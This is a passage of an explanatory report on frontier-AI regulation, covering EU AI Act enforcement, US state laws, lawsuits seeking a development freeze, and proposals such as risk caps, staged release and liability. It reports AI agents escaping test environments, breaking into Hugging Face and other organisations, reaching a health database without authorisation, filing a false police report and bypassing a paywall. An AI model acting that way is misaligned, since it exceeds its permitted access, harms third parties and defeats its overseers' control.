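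These powers let the Commission reject a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. They also divide the work of proof sensibly, because the developer must provide the evidence and the Commission must justify any restriction.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer in the worked example had a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €30 million, less than it earns from the model in a month. An order to withdraw the model would be a much stronger threat, because the developer would lose €100 million a year if a quarter of its earnings from the model came from the EU.

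To use these powers, regulators need staff who can check what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and claims about computing use.

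### Agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first reason to use these powers on frontier developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In November, the Commission asked for more details,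 including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The European Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

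The EU AI Office may not have the power to enforce the AI Act over the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

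The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. The exemption is broad. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing is meant for planned trials, not escapes. On the other hand, Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would achieve little if the Commission had to ignore everything that happened before release.

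The answer affects more than these two cases because developers use some of their most capable models internally for months before selling them. If Scannell is right, a model could do serious damage during that time, and the Commission could not review the decision to run it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

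| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Essentially the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
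| Can the state reject a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable? | No | No |

Both laws put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In California, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on each new frontier model they release and, for models they use internally, send summaries of the risks to the state.

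Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer still chooses what to promise. A company that commits to pausing at a precise threshold gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that promises to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

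New York came close to a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state could then have asked a court to overrule a developer's judgement. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and lawmakers agreed on a revised text that left out the ban.

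Neither law would cover the €3 losses in the worked example, because no single incident causes the €300 million total. The disaster is large enough to count, but SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and does not specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance each year is material.

### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. The order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that Congress had not regulated AI as of 12 November 2026, but that this might change now that Democrats had won control.

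Federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary measures. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that it includes no mandatory timeline or sanction. The FTC can investigate under its existing consumer protection powers. It reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

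### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. The plaintiffs want to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had that day, and to stop AI systems from autonomously directing or carrying out research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing models.

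The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the complaint describes five practices as unlawful:

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create AI that matches human intelligence, or a superintelligence that exceeds it
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
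- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

To show that a practice is unlawful, the nonprofits have to identify another law that it breaks. This is easiest for hacking because California has a computer crime law, which another nonprofit has already accused OpenAI of breaking. No comparable statute bans developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, a long-established legal wrong that covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

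### Weighing harm against usefulness

To find a public nuisance, a California court must decide that the interference with the public is both substantial and unreasonable. It judges reasonableness by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A nuisance can be public even if it affects people unequally, so the law suits widespread harm better than a test based on harm to one victim.

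*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits also call the companies' practices unfair. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice, some require the practice to go against a policy in a particular law, and some use the FTC's test, which counts only benefits to consumers or competition.

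The choice of test could decide the outcome of the worked example. Leaving the disaster aside, the model passes if a court weighs all its benefits but fails under the FTC's test. The test based on whether a policy was offended would not involve weighing benefits against harms.

A judge would find it much harder to weigh the benefits and harms of all future frontier models, because those models do not exist yet. The benefits might include new medicines, and the harms might include human extinction.

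### Using the companies' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the companies' own words to answer the obvious objection that the worst harms it alleges are speculative. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

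According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This disclosure may be the most useful of the statements, because companies prepare such filings carefully and can face legal liability for misleading investors. The disclosure also supports the economic argument that a developer would not pay the full cost of a disaster.

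These statements make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction, and they help show that the companies knew about it. They are weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because Altman spoke more than a decade ago and Amodei gave no probability that a particular model would cause a disaster. ABC News reports that Amodei also saw a 75% chance that AI's future goes well, so the defendants could quote that forecast as evidence of benefits.

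The complaint therefore also alleges that harm has already happened. It says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack and that OpenAI did not discover it until days later. Other AI agents allegedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. No court has tested these claims.

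The incidents are better evidence than the forecasts that developers can lose control of their systems, but they do not show that the next loss of control will be catastrophic. Stricter rules for test environments might prevent many such incidents without a freeze. Hetzscholdt similarly objects that the complaint treats an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them, although people safely use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty.

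### Obstacles to a freeze

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies did not immediately respond. The companies could make several arguments in their defence, but Bot Mutiny reported that none had filed a defence by 13 November.

The first issue could be whether the nonprofits have the right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna, as long as the organisation did not spend the resources on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits therefore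 have a better chance than they would in federal court, where the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not gain the right to sue by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The public nuisance claim may be harder, since private parties normally need a special injury of their own.

The companies could also argue that California's legislature already decided how to handle frontier AI when it chose disclosure in SB 53. Courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to ban conduct that another statute clearly permits. But requiring a company to describe a risk is different from permitting it to take that risk, which weakens the argument.

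A more serious problem is the scope of the order. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy that legislators or regulators are better suited to handle. A freeze would affect national security, medical research and competition with developers elsewhere, and someone would have to measure whether each new system was more capable than the old ones. A judge who believed every allegation about past incidents could still order better containment instead of a freeze.

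### Lawsuits by state governments

Several states are asking for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mostly over harm to young users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal. After Florida's filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, so a lawsuit may affect a developer's decisions before any ruling. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users. They want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, which would require OpenAI to prove safety.

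In a separate case about the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

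This lawsuit uses the same two legal theories as the nonprofits' case, but the attorney general does not have to show lost money or a special injury. The attorney general also acknowledges that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, but objects that other people should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. This is the externality argument in legal terms. A judge could accept it without deciding whether AI's total benefits exceed its total risks, and could order OpenAI to secure and monitor its tests.

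The financial penalties may be small by comparison. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so 80 escapes would cost OpenAI at most $200,000 if the court counted each one as a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court also counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

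## Rules designed for harms that balancing misses

Courts hearing these lawsuits have to apply existing law, but legislators could write new rules for the harms that balancing tests miss. Some proposals would set limits that apply regardless of the benefits. Others would change when a developer may release a model, who pays if it causes damage, or who can object.

### Limits that no benefit can override

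If a model is profitable enough, its benefits can outweigh almost any risk in a balancing test. A fixed limit prevents this by ruling out some risks before the weighing starts. Such a limit suits severe risks, including uncertain ones, but does nothing about a loss as small as €3.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines limits with balancing. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the highest risks as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", apart from exceptional cases. Below that level, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of jobs or electricity, but companies must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE suggests these upper limits:

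| Risk | Highest tolerable probability per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

It regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

The kind of limit matters a great deal when many people share a risk. If the disaster in the worked example killed 100,000 of the 100 million people exposed to it, each person's risk of dying would be 1 in 10 million a year. That is a tenth of the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, so the model would meet a limit on individual risk, but it might still exceed a limit on large accidents. If HSE's third limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the probability of an accident that killed 100,000 people could be no higher than 1 in 10 million a year,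 and the disaster in the example would be a thousand times too likely. However, HSE designed that limit for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is less strict and describes its safety targets as goals, not limits. One goal is for nuclear power to be about as safe for society as other viable ways of generating electricity, or safer.

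HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on preventing them. For AI, a more basic problem is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, so Koessler and colleagues advise against applying risk thresholds mechanically.

One aviation rule avoids this problem. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires more severe failures to be less likely, but it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that its model would stay safe if any one safeguard stopped working. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, stopped working for 11 months. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This test would be demanding for AI, since one prompt might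 get past several safeguards at once.

### One limit for all developers

Even if every developer stays within its own limit, the combined harm from their models may be too great. Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation and so missing the total.

Pollution law has dealt with this problem by capping total emissions. In 1990 the United States limited power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The cap eventually fell to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. A power station needed an allowance for each ton it emitted, even if nobody could prove that its smoke had damaged a particular lake, and it could buy allowances from others.

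Ten models like the one in the running example would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Suppose a regulator capped the total risk from ten developers at 1 in 10,000 a year and divided it equally among them. The developer in the example would be allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its model's present risk. It could meet the limit by buying the other nine developers' allowances or by adding safeguards that cut the risk by 90%. Those safeguards would raise the model's balance from −€200 million to +€250 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the safeguards.

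The weakness of this proposal is that the risk is hard to measure. A power station can measure the sulphur dioxide in its chimney, but a developer would have to estimate its share of the disaster risk, and would gain from a low estimate. Cumulative caps are more practical for things that regulators can count. For instance, a city could limit how many faces the police and shops may scan in a year, which would address a diffuse harm that the court in *Bridges* declined to add up.

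### Testing on a few people first

Another approach is to let a developer release a model to a small group first and decide on wider release later. This is useful when the harm is uncertain and the small release could reveal more about it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this with one developer, many identical households and two periods. Each person who uses the AI benefits from it but also does a little harm to everyone. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or only to some people. A wider release is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI is. In the second period, the developer can expand sales or withdraw the product.

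Suppose the AI is worth €100 to each user, and each user is expected to cause €0.0002 of harm to each of a million people. That adds up to €200 of harm per user, so society loses €100 on every sale. But the developer bears only €0.0002 of that harm and can charge up to €100, so it sells to everyone.

A government could make the developer pay for the harm after it happens. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and the regulator expect the same harm. But a developer that expects to pay €50 per user when the regulator expects €200 will still sell. A tax set in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, avoids much of this problem. However, an optimistic developer will still test on too many people, because it is too confident that the test will lead to a profitable release. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would pretend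 to be more worried to pay less.

The paper's main result is that the regulator can get the best outcome by limiting the number of users directly, without knowing the developer's beliefs. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it permits a limited test, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The test should be larger if society has more to gain from a well-informed decision later, and smaller if each extra tester adds more expected harm.

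In the model, direct limits work better than taxes only for setting the size of the first test. In the second period, a tax can work just as well, because the regulator can take all the revenue from a harmful product. The model also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so it cannot show what happens if the regulator is too cautious and the developer is right.

Staged release already exists in other industries. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator introduced "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues say more than 50 regulators have since done the same. They also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although that restriction was voluntary.

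In the worked example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's yearly risk of disaster is 2 in 10,000 and a 50% chance that it is zero, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a one-year test on 1% of users would reveal which is true, and that gains and losses are proportional to the number of users.

| Policy | Expected balance in the first year | Expected balance in each later year |
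|---|---|---|
| Ban the model | €0 | €0 |
| Release it to everyone and never withdraw it | −€200 million | −€200 million |
| Test it, then approve or withdraw it | −€2 million | +€150 million |

A safe model would bring society €300 million a year, while a dangerous one would cost it €700 million. The regulator approves only the safe one, so society gains an average of €150 million a year.

The result depends on a good test. If the test missed half of the dangerous models and the regulator approved every model that passed, society would lose an average of €25 million a year. To be worthwhile, the test would have to catch more than four in seven dangerous models. Testers would have to look for dangerous abilities and near misses rather than wait for a disaster, because even a dangerous model would almost certainly get through the year without one.

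Withdrawal also has to be possible. If someone publishes or steals a copy of the model, an order to stop selling it will achieve little. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should forbid any product whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, which would rule out the invented model.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes to other people, including harm that was unlikely when the developer released the model. Regulators do not have to predict the harm, and liability works best when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do. But victims have to trace the harm to a particular model, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

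Guerreiro and colleagues examine this last problem by assuming that a developer never pays more than its revenue. Making the developer pay after harm occurs then fails, even when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage above its revenue. Limiting the number of users still works.

Compulsory insurance can raise the amount available, but only as far as insurers can pay. Suppose the developer in the running example again has €50 billion in assets, but must also buy €100 billion of cover:

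| Who pays for the €5 trillion disaster | Most they could pay | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | €50 billion | €5 million |
| Insurer | €100 billion | €10 million |
| Public | The remaining €4.85 trillion | €485 million |

Even if the developer paid a fair premium and compensated everyone for the €3 losses, it would expect to keep €85 million a year and would release the model. Its expected profit would fall to zero only if it bought about €950 billion of cover. Insurers may not want to sell even the smaller policy, since some major ones have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate cover.

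Nuclear power has a similar problem. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any larger loss. AI developers could also set up a shared fund, which would give them a reason to watch each other's safety practices, but it would probably be too small to cover the worst disasters.

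A government could instead charge the developer in the running example €500 million a year for the risk it creates. The charge would deter the release without anybody holding €5 trillion in reserve. But victims would have no more money to claim if the disaster happened anyway, and the government would need to estimate the probability of the disaster, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

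### Giving the public a say

Financial rules do little for people who lose too little to sue or who share an interest that no individual can claim. Smuha proposes three remedies based on European environmental law, where people can often act without showing that a polluter has harmed them personally:

- **Public assessments.** Before a public authority bought an AI system, it would publish an assessment of the effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anyone could comment. Independent auditors could check the system once it was in use.
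- **Public monitoring.** An agency would collect information on AI's long-term effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
- **Rights for everyone.** Anyone could ask for information about AI systems in public use, take part in decisions about them, and go to court if an authority broke the rules. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, already gives people similar rights in environmental matters.

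She would consider extending these rights to private systems that shape public life, such as social media platforms. An association could then go to court to defend fair elections, which would be difficult under *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

She was criticizing the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which gave citizens no right to complain to the authorities. Under the final Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but the public has no general right to comment on an assessment before a system goes into use.

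Such rights can also be used to delay projects that would benefit many people. Opponents of wind farms and railways have done this through environmental reviews and lawsuits, and a profession threatened by AI could do the same. Smuha acknowledges that she did not examine the environmental remedies' shortcomings. She also notes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, though she thinks a monitoring agency could break it down into more concrete indicators.

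Collective data rights would give similar powers to the communities that a system affects. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) gives the example of navigation apps that send drivers through quiet residential streets. The residents get more traffic and pollution, but the app may hold no data about them, so data protection law gives them no say.

For the report, a law firm examined three comparable cases under British law: police patrols planned from old crime data, train fares that rise with demand, and social media moderation. It found gaps in the affected groups' legal protection in all three. Tennison recommends consulting everyone a system affects, not only those whose data it uses, and being more open about its effects on groups. She also wants groups to be able to claim redress for harms too small for each person to claim alone. Applied to the legitimate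 interest test, these changes would bring in people such as victims of phishing emails.

The idea of collective rights builds on Indigenous peoples' claims to control data about their land, languages and knowledge. Those peoples often have institutions that can speak for them, but phishing victims do not. Somebody would have to decide who belongs to a group and who represents it. Tennison considers the objection that collective rights might weaken individual ones, since a group's leaders could agree to something that harms some of its members. She founded a campaign to give communities more power over data and AI, so she is not neutral on whether these rights are needed.

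### What the rules themselves cost

All these rules impose costs, which large companies can usually bear more easily than small ones. A rule that costs €20 million a year to comply with would take 5% of what the developer in the worked example earns from its model, but two-thirds of the earnings of a rival that makes €30 million. A cumulative cap could protect established companies even more if they received their allowances free and newcomers had to buy them. Under staged release, a large developer could lobby the regulator to keep a competitor's model in testing. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this kind of regulatory capture as a significant risk, but leave it out of their model.

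Legislators can exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53. That protects competition, but a small developer's model could be just as dangerous.

Caution also has a cost if the hypothetical model is safe. Restricting it to 1% of users for a year would cost society €297 million in lost benefits. A permanent ban would cost €300 million every year, and people might never find out that it was unnecessary.

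Detailed rules can also become outdated. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific requirements, though clearer and easier to enforce than broad principles, encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts supervise developers closely, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but regulators need enough skilled staff to challenge how developers interpret the principles.

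### How weak safety rules can backfire

A safety rule can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, and the second company then decides how much to add. A safer product brings in more revenue, which the two companies share, but each further safety improvement costs more than the last.

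The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which the costs and revenue per unit of safety are all set to 1, and assumes that the companies split the revenue equally. Safety and profit are in abstract units.

| Rule | Safety provided by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.38 for the second company | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
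| Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the second company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the weak rule, the developer knows that the second company must reach 0.38 regardless and can still make a small profit by doing so. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety, and the second company does only what the law requires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule reduces safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue.

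In the last row, stronger rules for both companies double the level of safety and raise each company's profit. Each would gain if both spent more on safety, but without the rules neither could rely on the other to do so. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a hospital buying a system that gives medical advice, but less so when the harm falls on strangers, such as the victims of phishing emails, because customers have little reason to pay to protect them. Without a rule, the companies might provide hardly any of that kind of safety, so even a weak minimum could not reduce it much. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest for harms that the market already does something to prevent.
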